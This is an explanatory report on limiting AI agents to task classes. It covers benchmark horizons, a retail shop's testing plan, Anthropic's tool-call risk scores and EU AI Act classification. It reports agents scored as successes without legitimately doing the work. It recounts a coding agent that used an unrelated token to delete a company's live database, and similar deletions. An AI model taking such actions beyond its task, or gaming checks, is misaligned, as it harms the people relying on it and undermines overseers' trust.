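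Requiring higher reliability limits an agent to much shorter tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises a METR report on the best public models of early 2026, which had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours but an 80 percent horizon of only about 1.5 hours, an eighth as long. A shop might want 99 percent reliability. On METR's type of curve, the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task gets eight times longer. Here that factor is four, because the odds fall from 4 to 1 at 1.5 hours to even at 12 hours. For odds of 99 to 1, the task would have to be about 985 times shorter than 12 hours, or about 44 seconds.

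That figure is an extrapolation, and METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because doing so would require many more very short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to distrust it. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship between task length and difficulty, and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. If the same holds outside software, knowing that a person can process a refund in five minutes is little help in predicting whether an agent will get it right.

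An agent may pass a benchmark's automatic check without doing the work. According to Metavert, reviewers judged that at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes on METR's tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

#### Tests and models that change

A benchmark stops being informative once the best models pass nearly all of it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes this happening to METR's suite. The estimated 50 percent horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the suite had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

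Near this limit, the testers' choices matter more. In January 2026, METR (2026) remeasured the same models with new tasks and new test software. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. Two months later, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

Public scores also lag behind model updates. METR takes at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and in May 2026 its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. When a supplier has just updated a model, the only published score may be for the previous version. The new version is probably better on average, but it can still be worse on some task classes.

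### From a public score to a defensible claim

Suppose the shop's supplier advertises a score of 90 percent on a retail benchmark. The shop can work towards a claim of its own in six steps:

1. **Sort the benchmark's tasks.** The shop reads the individual tasks, sorts them into its own task classes and asks the supplier for results on each. It ignores exchanges, which its agent may not do.
2. **Record the setup.** It notes the model version, the surrounding software, the benchmark release, the limit on turns and the number of attempts per task. If the supplier won't disclose these, the shop can't compare the score with anyone else's.
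3. **Use the score to reject models.** A model that often fails tidy, simulated refunds is unlikely to do better with real ones. A high score only earns a model a place in the local tests.
4. **Test locally.** The shop runs the agent on a copy of its order system, with its real tools and policy, and draws past requests at random within each class. It decides beforehand what counts as a failure. For refunds that means the wrong item, amount or card, and for order questions it means any false statement, so staff have to read the answers.
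5. **Repeat some of the tests.** Extra runs of the same request show how consistent the agent is. They don't count as new requests when the shop calculates its upper limits.
6. **State the conditions and an end date.** The claim lapses if the model, the prompt, the tools or the policy changes, until the shop has run its tests again.

The shop spends its 600 tests as planned, with these invented results.

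| Task class | Tests | Failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order questions | 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Change to a saved address | 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| Change to a new address | 150 | 1 | 3.1% |
| Refund for a broken or wrong item | 250 | 2 | 2.5% |

Before testing, the shop decided that it could accept a 2.5 percent failure rate for refunds. It then runs 50 of the refund requests four times each. The agent gets 48 right every time. It fails each of the other two at least once, and both involve orders paid for partly with a gift card. One of the two failures in the main test also involved a gift card order.

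Three cases are too few to prove a pattern, but a plausible explanation is that the agent's refund tool accepts only one destination for the money. For now, the shop has its staff handle refunds on gift card orders, and it plans to run new tests before changing that. It keeps the gift card failure in its results, because removing it would make the remaining refunds look better based on a rule the shop invented after seeing the data.

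The shop can now write down what it knows about refunds: "We tested this version of the agent, with our tools and current policy, on 250 randomly chosen requests from last year for refunds of broken or wrong items. It made two errors. We are 95 percent confident that its failure rate on such requests is below 2.5 percent. This statement expires in three months, or sooner if we change the agent."

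## Checking whether a task class predicts harm

The shop's tests measured the failure rate for refunds, but not how much damage a wrong refund does compared with, say, a wrong delivery address. Excluding a class of task makes a deployment much safer only if that class would have done more harm than the permitted classes. Road type does predict harm, since some types have far more deaths per mile than others. There is less evidence for task classes, and it is more mixed.

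### Differences between classes and within them

Task classes can differ in average harm and still predict the harm of a single task poorly, because tasks within a class may differ even more. The table below gives invented harm scores for nine tasks, from 1 (a mistake would hardly matter) to 10 (a mistake would do serious harm).

| Task class | Task | Changes live records? | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
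| Coding | Explain an error message | No | 1 |
| | Rewrite a function in a test copy | No | 2 |
| | Put a new version of the website online | Yes | 6 |
| Customer service | Answer a question about an order | No | 2 |
| | Change a delivery address | Yes | 4 |
| | Issue a refund | Yes | 6 |
| Data analysis | Summarise last month's sales | No | 1 |
| | Chart sales by region | No | 1 |
| | Correct the stock counts | Yes | 4 |

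The average score is 3 for coding, 4 for customer service, 2 for data analysis and 3 overall. To measure the total spread, take each task's distance from the overall average, square it and add up the results. That gives 34. Then replace each task's score with the average for its class and do the same sum again, which gives 6. The share of the spread that lies between classes is

6 / 34 = 18%

and the other 82 percent lies within them. A deployer who knew only a task's class could not guess its harm score much better than one who knew nothing about it.

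Sorting the same tasks by whether they change live records works much better. Tasks that change them average 5, the rest average 1.4, and the difference between the two groups accounts for 85 percent of the spread. This is a simple division into action classes, which group actions by their effects, whatever task they serve.

These scores exaggerate the contrast to make the method clear, and real scores could favour task classes instead. A real calculation should give common tasks more weight than rare ones. It should also check the result on new tasks, because splitting classes further can never lower the share of variation between them, and nine classes of one task each would score a meaningless 100 percent. The worst task in each class should be examined separately, since one deleted database can do more harm than years of small mistakes.

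### Anthropic's scores for a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to providing real harm scores for agents. It randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. Claude read each call in context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and gave it two scores from 1 to 10.

A risk score of 1 means the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it is working independently. The researchers then clustered similar actions and averaged the scores in each cluster.

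The risk score, as defined, mainly measures severity. An action that almost never goes wrong but would be disastrous if it did could score higher than one that causes small errors every day. A deployer would still have to find out how often its own agent fails.

Software engineering accounted for nearly 50 percent of the tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Most actions were low-risk, and 0.8 percent, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible.

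That 0.8 percent can't be used to rank task classes, because it covers the whole sample. If all the irreversible actions were in software engineering, they would make up about 1.6 percent of that field's calls, but in a field with 2 percent of the traffic they would make up 40 percent. Irreversible actions also aren't necessarily harmful. Anthropic's example of one, sending an email to a customer, usually does no damage.

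The post lists ten clusters with high average risk or autonomy. Eight of them are in this table, with shortened descriptions.

| Cluster | Risk | Autonomy | Listed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building hidden backdoors that steal API keys | 6.0 | 8.0 | Risk |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 | Risk |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 | Risk |
| Deploying patches to production web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 | Risk |
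| Responding to fire emergencies | 3.6 | 5.2 | Risk |
| Testing ways to steal credentials | 3.3 | 8.3 | Autonomy |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 | Autonomy |
| Monitoring the health of computer systems | 1.1 | 8.0 | Autonomy |

A class called "IT work" could include both system monitoring and patch deployment, but their risk scores are 2.5 points apart. Deploying a patch changes a live system, while monitoring mostly reads from it. A company that permitted IT work because monitoring is harmless would also permit changes to its live website.

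Retrieving patient records doesn't fit that explanation. It only reads data, as monitoring does, yet it scores 3.3 points higher than monitoring and even outscores deploying patches. The risk presumably comes from whose records they are. In this case, the field of work adds information that the distinction between reading and writing leaves out.

These comparisons show that risk can vary both within a broad class and between classes, but not which variation is larger. Anthropic chose the clusters as examples of extremes, so ordinary work is missing. To protect privacy, it also left out any cluster with too few calls or customers. Calculating a share like the 18 percent above would require every cluster's score, sorted by class and weighted by traffic.

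The scores also come from a model, Claude, which had no fixed criteria for each level. Anthropic treats them as more useful for comparing actions than for judging any one of them, so the 4.4 for patient records doesn't mean four times the risk of monitoring. The field of each call was also visible to Claude, which may have scored medical work as risky partly because it was medical. The task class would then seem to predict harm only because that assumption was built into the scores. Records of actual losses would not have this weakness.

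Some of the actions may not have been real. Anthropic can't tell whether an agent's trades went through, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations. The riskiest cluster in the table may therefore not have endangered anyone, and the surprisingly low score for cryptocurrency trading might partly reflect simulated trades.

About 73 percent of the calls also appeared to have a person involved in some way, though Anthropic found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for highly complex ones. A task class may have few accidents because people supervise the work, so a deployer who removes that supervision can't count on accidents staying rare.

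### Stakes by occupation

*How are AI agents used?* bases its measure of harm on surveys of human workers instead of a model's judgment. Its author, Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model matched each tool to an O*NET task, and so to an occupation. Stein then gave the tool that occupation's stakes score, on a scale from 0 to 100. He calls scores below 50 low, 50 to 75 medium, and above 75 high.

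The stakes rating comes from an O*NET survey question about how workers' decisions usually affect other people or their employer's image, reputation or finances. Singulariki's *Impact of Decisions on Co-workers or Company Results*, which republishes O*NET data, gives an average rating of 3.78 out of 5 for this question across 894 occupations.

This measures influence, which includes good results as well as bad ones. O*NET's separate "Consequence of Error" item sounds much closer to hazard. According to Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*, the item measures how serious a mistake would usually be if the worker could not easily correct it, and the average rating is only 3.03.

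The choice between the two questions could change which occupations count as high-stakes. If the 1-to-5 scale converts evenly to 0 to 100, the average occupation scores about 70 for the impact of its decisions, which makes it medium-stakes. It scores about 51 for the consequences of its errors, which would put it almost in the low band. Stein considers the absolute values too imprecise to print on the chart.

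An occupation's stakes explain only about 3 percent of the variation in how many action tools it has. Finance stands out because accountants, financial managers and similar occupations have more action tools than their stakes predict.

The 3 percent figure is based on the number of tools that developers have published for each occupation. The calculation doesn't include harm, so it can't show that task classes fail to predict it. The finance result is a good reason to look closely, because it means that agents have many ways to act in a field where decisions matter, but it doesn't measure how often accidents happen either.

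Giving each occupation a single score also hides differences within the occupation, which Stein's examples suggest are large. In high-stakes occupations, the tools typically support the less serious parts of the job. A medical tool, for example, might process images but not authorise prescriptions. Some tools may also be matched to the wrong occupation. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning agreed with the model's broadest task labels 78 percent of the time, and Stein describes the narrower labels, which are used to choose the occupation, as less reliable.

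The study is more informative about what agents can do. Over the 16 months, action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads, while the share of tools that only perceive or reason fell. The blog version of *How are AI agents used?* gives the starting figure as 24 percent instead of the paper's 27, but the difference hardly affects the trend.

"Action" covers both editing a text file and moving money, so a rise in action tools does not imply an equal rise in harm. Downloads also measure installations rather than uses, and Stein counts every tool in a downloaded package as used once.

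The kind of tool matters at least as much. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any code, grew from 41 to 50 percent of downloads. Of those downloads, 94 percent involved the ability to act (95 percent in the blog version). A tool that only sends cryptocurrency has an obvious risk, but an agent can use the same browser tool to read a train timetable or empty a savings account. Stein acknowledges that the method can't classify what agents do with such a tool, so the tool's name and occupation are not much help in judging the hazard. The deployer has to know what the agent is doing and which accounts the browser is logged in to.

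### A coding task that deleted a company's bookings

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. It ran into a problem with login details and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It needed a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. A single tool call deleted the live database, and the whole thing took about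 nine seconds.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental desks to collect their cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping the firms rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The loss was temporary. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Railway recovered the data on the Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Railway had separate disaster backups, which Crane had not known Railway could use.

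*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, explains why nothing stopped the deletion. A person deleting a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used an older route, meant for programs, that deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to that route.

The two companies disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to do this, while Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but that the process of creating a token didn't make that choice obvious. Each had a reason to blame the other. However, they agree that this token could delete live data and that deletion took effect immediately, which is enough to explain the damage.

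Crane also published what the model wrote when asked why it had done this, including that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible one whether or not it matches what happened.

A task bound that permitted "coding in the staging environment" would have let this work begin. The deletion was outside any sensible reading of that class, but a written limit could not have stopped it. A token restricted to web addresses or to staging would have. A 48-hour delay before the deletion took effect would have made the mistake easy to undo. None of these measures depends on whether the agent's task counts as coding, testing or repairs.

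Similar accidents happened before and after this one. Fortune (2025) reported that a coding agent from Replit wiped a customer's database during a freeze on changes. In July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) described how the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes.

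All four agents were coding agents, but this doesn't show that coding is more dangerous than other work. Software engineering made up about half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, so it should produce a large share of the accidents even if it is no riskier. To compare the risk of task classes, we need the number of accidents per thousand tasks, which news reports don't give.

### Kind of work or kind of access

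The PocketOS case supports the view that hazard depends on permissions, on whether actions can be undone and on what data the agent can reach. If that is right, a deployer who knows these things gains nothing from also knowing the task class. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from the code that runs it, without setting the agent any particular task. Someone could inspect an agent's permissions in the same way.

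But permissions describe what an agent can do to a record, and leave out what people use the record for. The PocketOS token would have allowed the same actions on a database of holiday photos, but drivers were stranded because this database held their bookings. Suppose two agents have the same permissions to read a file and send emails, and neither can take an email back. One sends a shop's newsletter and the other sends biopsy results to patients. Sending the wrong message would be much worse in the second case.

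Someone who thinks hazard depends on access could correctly reply that biopsy results are sensitive data, and that the deployer already takes data into account. But they would be conceding much of the case for task classes, because to sort data by how badly people could be hurt, a deployer has to ask what the data are for. The answer will often be a kind of work, such as diagnosing patients or paying wages. For example, "medical work" and "medical data" would both have flagged the patient records in Anthropic's table.

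The kind of work also affects how soon anyone notices a mistake, because some work is much harder to check. An agent's permissions would not show this difference. PocketOS's customers found out within a day that their bookings were gone, but a wrong figure in a tax return could go unnoticed for years, and an agent could repeat the error in every return it prepared.

Task class and access are therefore better seen as describing different parts of the same harm. Roughly,

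expected harm = chance of a mistake × number of people it reaches × harm to each × share nobody can put right

Task class mainly helps predict the chance of a mistake and the harm to each person. Permissions limit how many people a mistake can affect, and reversibility determines how much of the harm remains. Expected harm is the product of these factors, so making any one of them small enough keeps the total small. PocketOS could have kept its coding agent and greatly reduced the expected harm by using a token with narrower permissions.

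Restricting access is the better first step because it lets the deployer keep the useful work in a class, but it isn't always enough. An agent that tells patients their test results has to see and send those results, and a false diagnosis can't be taken back once a patient has read it. If the agent fails too often and nobody can check each message, excluding the class is the only way left to prevent the harm.

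Narrow task classes can also give some information about an agent's access. "Deploying patches to production" specifies a live system, while "coding" does not. How much harm varies between classes, compared with within them, therefore depends heavily on how finely a deployer divides the work. Broad classes probably predict harm badly by themselves. A class that also names the records involved and the effect of the action should predict it much better, though neither study has figures that test this directly. Stein suggests that future research should distinguish actions by how reversible and consequential they are, and adds that the distinctions may have to differ by sector.

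### What the retail agent's mistakes would cost

The shop can now estimate the cost of failures in each task class. It multiplies the upper limit on the class's failure rate, taken from its tests, by the cost of a typical failure after subtracting the value of any money or goods it recovers. All the figures are invented.

| Task class | Failures per 1,000 requests (upper limit) | Cost of each failure | Loss per 1,000 requests |
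|---|---|---|---|
| Order questions | 47 | €2 | €94 |
| Change to a saved address | 30 | €15 | €450 |
| Change to a new address | 31 | €80 | €2,480 |
| Refund for a broken or wrong item | 25 | €40 | €1,000 |

Order questions have the highest limit on failures and the lowest loss, because a wrong answer usually leads to a short phone call. Address changes have a loss 26 times as high, because a parcel sent to the wrong place may never come back. The shop had been most worried about refunds, but the refund ceiling already limits the cost of each mistake, and address changes have no such ceiling.

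The shop then looks for differences within the new-address class. One request in ten concerns an order worth more than 300 euros, and a failure on one of those costs 350 euros on average, compared with 50 euros for any other order. The expensive orders therefore account for 44 percent of the loss. Passing them to the staff leaves the agent with 900 of every 1,000 requests and reduces its expected loss from 2,480 euros to 1,395. The class was useful for predicting harm, but the limit also had to include the value of the order.

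These estimates cover only the kinds of mistakes that the shop has put a price on. After reading about PocketOS, its manager also checks what each tool could do if the agent used it for another purpose. The order lookup tool passes the agent's queries to the database through an account that can delete orders as well as read them. The agent could therefore have made the most expensive mistake, deleting orders, with a tool meant for order questions, the class with the lowest estimated cost in the table. The shop switches the tool to an account that can only read.

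## Matching task classes to legal lists of uses

For some tasks, the law sets conditions regardless of what the shop estimates its agent's mistakes would cost. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and regulates AI systems largely by their purpose. It prohibits some practices and lists other uses as high-risk. High-risk uses are lawful, but the companies involved must meet requirements for risk management, accuracy and human oversight, among other things. For many other systems, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

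The AI Act's general definitions already cover agents, so they are not a separate category, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act*, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The Commission's most detailed advice on the high-risk list, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), is also provisional. It appeared in May and will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The target for the final version is the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines*.

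The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Duties for the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of stand-alone uses, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

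### Intended purpose

The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, defined as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The provider is the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents show the intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use.

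The supplier that sold the retail agent is its provider, and the shop is the deployer. If the shop had built the agent itself around another company's model, the shop would be the agent's provider, and the other company would have separate duties for the model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act regulates the model and the agent built on it separately.

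An intended purpose is the closest thing in the Act to an operational design domain (ODD), since in both cases the maker states in advance what the system is for. But while a car that leaves its ODD has to hand over control or reach a safe state, an agent working outside its intended purpose can carry on, though the provider's legal duties may pass to whoever gave it that work.

### Prohibited practices

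Article 5 of the EU AI Act originally prohibited eight practices, including some kinds of social scoring and inferring the emotions of employees or pupils. Since 2 December 2026, it has also prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

Intended purpose matters less for the new prohibitions. They also cover a system intended for another use if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks adequate safeguards. The provider of a general-purpose image generator therefore can't avoid the prohibitions by describing it as a tool for designers.

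The European Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities especially relevant to agents. Both bans concern how a system does its work, so a list of permitted tasks cannot rule out violations. For example, the retail agent might deceive a customer into giving up a valid refund while doing the class of task the shop allows. Whether that broke the law would depend partly on how much harm it did.

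### The uses in Annex III

Annex III covers eight areas, divided into about 25 uses. Only those uses are high-risk, not everything in the area.

| Area | Example of a listed use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance by their faces |
| Critical infrastructure | Keeping an electricity or water supply safe |
| Education | Deciding who gets a place at a school or university |
| Employment | Selecting job applicants |
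| Essential services | Assessing a person's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Judging how reliable evidence is |
| Migration and borders | Helping to examine visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting a judge |

A small change in how an agent does a task can turn the task into a listed use. Recognising emotions from biometric data is a listed use, and the European Commission counts a person's voice as biometric but not the content of typed text. The retail agent can therefore detect anger in a customer's typed message without doing anything listed. If the shop had the agent answer phone calls and detect anger from the sound of customers' voices, the use would probably be high-risk.

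Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot take a use off the high-risk list just by having a person check the results, because human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status.

### Exemptions for minor tasks

Some work within a listed use has little effect on the outcome. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that does only one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents
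- improving finished human work, such as polishing a text without changing its conclusion
- detecting patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing files

These exemptions are closer to task classes than the rest of the Act is, because they describe activities, but they depend on fine distinctions. For example, the draft guidelines describe two chatbots that help an official decide whether someone should receive a public healthcare or care benefit. The chatbot that supplies facts from the file, such as the applicant's age, is exempt, while the one that answers legal questions about the case is high-risk because its answers shape the decision. A task class called "answering the official's questions" would include both the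 exempt use and the high-risk one.

According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission appears to exempt a low-risk system only if it meets one of the four conditions. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemptions may be narrower than many providers expect. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid its duties.

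A system in a listed use cannot be exempt if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their finances, reliability or behaviour. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system that looks for unusual hiring decisions might otherwise be exempt, but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

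However, profiling does not make an unlisted use high-risk. Suppose the shop's agent estimates how likely a customer is to make false refund claims. This is profiling, and data protection law applies, but Annex III has no entry for refunds.

In the draft guidelines, the European Commission also treats several agents as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision in a listed use. For example, one agent might collect job applications, another score them and a third write to the applicants. Calling the collection step "procedural" would not exempt it if it fed the scoring. The law firm Freshfields says the remaining exception covers only parts that are genuinely separable, do only procedural or preparatory work, and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

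### When a general-purpose agent does listed work

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their makers sell them for almost any kind of work. Suppose an employer uses one to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Whether the employer has done this depends on the maker's original intended purpose. The table applies the draft guidelines to three possibilities.

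| What the maker has published | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|
| Documents that present the agent as suitable for any office work, without exclusions | The maker, because the intended purpose includes hiring |
| Terms of service that exclude hiring, but advertising that shows the agent ranking applicants | The maker, because the advertising contradicts the exclusion |
| Terms, instructions and advertising that all clearly exclude hiring | Probably the employer, because it has changed the intended purpose |

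Instructions that exclude listed uses can therefore be enough, provided that the maker's other published material agrees with them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, welcome this as a clarification. Lawyers had not settled whether a provider's description was enough, or whether authorities could look at how people used the agent. Gardhouse and her colleagues worry that agents with serious effects could avoid the Act's main duties if the description were decisive.

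*Boiling the Frog* (2026), which introduces a safety benchmark for agents, puts more of the responsibility on makers. It considers an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications, and concludes that the provider's duties fall on the agent's maker even though the employee chose the use. It cites the draft guidelines' statement that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose. In context, though, that statement is about human oversight, and means that adding a human reviewer does not make hiring any less high-risk. It does not settle who is responsible when a user ignores the maker's clear exclusion of a use. If the maker were always responsible, Article 25 would have little effect in such cases.

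It is less clear whether a single request from one employee is enough to change a system's intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may answer this.

Nannini and colleagues advise makers of general-purpose agents either to exclude listed uses both by contract and by technical means, or to build for the strictest requirements they can foresee. Technical exclusion goes further than the draft guidelines, which focus on how the maker describes and presents the product. It also makes practical sense, because an agent that can open a folder of applications can rank them even if its instructions exclude ranking.

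A clear exclusion has a drawback for the deployer. When a deployer becomes the provider, the original maker normally has to help by sharing technical documents, disclosing known weaknesses and giving access for testing. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the amended Article 25 removes this duty if the maker "clearly specified" that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. The employer in the table would then have to meet the provider's duties for an agent it didn't build, without a right to the maker's help.

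### An American list and a company's list

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies use AI. It calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on people, such as decisions about their access to credit, housing or work. It also lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, though an agency can record why a given system is not. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt safeguards, including testing before use and human oversight. The memorandum applies only to federal agencies, not to private businesses such as shops.

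AI companies also set conditions, and these can apply to private firms before the law does. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 treats several fields as high-risk, including law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing. If a business uses Claude for advice or decisions that affect consumers in these fields, a qualified professional must review the output first, and the business must disclose that it used AI. Finance here includes deciding whether someone is creditworthy, so a shop using Claude for that would have had to meet these conditions in 2025, two years before the Act's high-risk duties begin.

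The same credit decision could therefore have a different status under each list. If an agent's score were a minor factor, it might fall outside the American definition, because the score would not be a principal basis for the decision. Review by a professional makes the use acceptable under Anthropic's policy, but the use is high-risk under the AI Act even with that review.

### How well the lists work as task taxonomies

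These lists group uses mainly by what the affected person could lose, such as a job, a home or a loan. Nannini and colleagues compare an agent that screens job applicants with one that summarises meeting notes. The two can use identical technology, but the first must meet the full high-risk requirements, while the second has only transparency duties. An activity such as summarising documents can therefore be a listed use in one of a deployer's departments but not in another.

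Most of what agents do is not on the legal lists of high-risk uses. Nannini and colleagues sort common deployments into nine categories and match each to the laws that apply. They mark recruitment and healthcare as high-risk. Customer service, finance, research and IT operations become high-risk only in some circumstances, such as when they feed into credit decisions or run critical infrastructure. Coding, marketing and personal assistance have no high-risk entry. Yet software engineering made up about half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's bookings was doing this kind of unlisted work.

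*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act's risk levels come from an abstract assessment by lawmakers and the Commission, so its lists are not based on records of accidents. Some of the boundaries are hard to explain by harm alone. Under the draft guidelines, an agent that sets the price of a person's health insurance is high-risk, but one that checks whether a claim is valid or calculates the payment is not. A patient might well suffer more from a wrongly rejected claim than from a high premium. Deployers should therefore not assume that an unlisted use is safe.

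Timing is also a problem, because a provider has to classify a system by its intended use before putting it on the market or into service. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system's boundaries can be set at that point and that its risks will then stay fairly stable. But one sentence from a user can change an agent's use. If the retail agent can see a customer's past orders and missed payments, a member of staff could ask it whether the customer seems likely to pay, and no one would have to alter the software. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, propose shifting oversight towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates what agents do.

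Unlike O*NET, Annex III is exhaustive, has the same legal effect throughout the EU, and comes with Commission examples on both sides of its boundaries. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add or remove uses, but it makes those changes through published legal acts. Annex III works well for finding the few task classes that bring extra legal duties. It cannot supply the rest of a task bound, because it does not distinguish between tasks such as issuing a refund and changing an address.

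### The retail agent and payment by instalments

None of the retail agent's current tasks is listed in Annex III. The shop still has other duties, because the agent handles personal data and customers have to know they are talking to an AI. The manager now wants the agent to help customers who want to pay in instalments. That could mean several things, so the shop checks each one against the draft guidelines.

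| Proposed task | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the terms or help a customer fill in the form | Unlisted | The agent supports the customer but assesses nothing |
| Look for forged income statements | Unlisted | The credit entry excludes the detection of financial fraud |
| Predict whether a customer will keep up the payments | High-risk | This is an assessment of creditworthiness |
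| Recommend yes or no to a member of staff | High-risk | The recommendation influences the decision |
| Handle a complaint about a refusal | Unlisted | The agent does not assess the customer again |

The high-risk entries in the table assume that paying for a lamp in instalments counts as an essential service, which is debatable. The European Commission includes "the offering of loans and credit" among essential services but leaves out special loans, such as those for holidays. The shop could argue that credit for a decorative lamp should be left out too. But the provider would have to show the authorities that the system was only for non-essential services, and a system meant for both kinds is high-risk, so it is safer to assume that the entry applies.

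An exemption would not help, because predicting whether a person can pay means evaluating their finances, which is profiling. The shop also could not avoid the entry by having the retail agent summarise each customer's payment history for another agent to score, because the two agents would count as one system.

The shop could also become the provider. If the supplier's documents clearly exclude credit decisions and the shop adds them anyway, the shop changes the agent's intended purpose. It would then take on duties meant for companies that build credit-scoring software.

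A simpler solution is to offer three instalments on every order below 100 euros. That rule depends only on the size of the order, so nobody has to assess the customer's creditworthiness. The agent can explain the offer, and ordinary software can apply it.

### Checking a task bound against a legal list

A deployer can make the same check for any legal list:

1. **Describe each task class in full.** Record what the agent does, what data it uses, which systems it changes and whom the result affects. Nannini and colleagues consider an inventory of this kind the provider's most basic task, because a class's name rarely shows which laws apply.
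2. **Check for prohibited practices.** Look at how the agent might carry out permitted work, as well as at what the work is.
3. **Compare each class with the exact wording of the list.** Follow the agent's output to the decision it feeds, even if another system or company makes that decision. Note the date of the list and of any guidelines.
4. **Split classes that cross a boundary.** The shop permits "explain instalment terms" and excludes "assess, score or recommend customers for instalments".
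5. **Look for profiling before relying on an exemption.** If the system profiles people in a listed use, Article 6(3) cannot help. If it doesn't, ask the provider for its written assessment and look for the system in the EU database.
6. **Find out who the provider is.** Read the supplier's advertising as well as its contract, and ask about any contradictions before adding a task.
7. **Check the other rules.** These include data protection law, laws for the sector and the usage policy of the company that supplies the model.
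8. **Repeat the check after changes.** AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* recommends reviewing the classification whenever the agent's purpose, data access, tools or affected users change. A new version of the list is another reason. For any class where the answer depends on the draft guidelines, the shop should check again when the final version appears.

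## Writing the bound with permitted actions and controls

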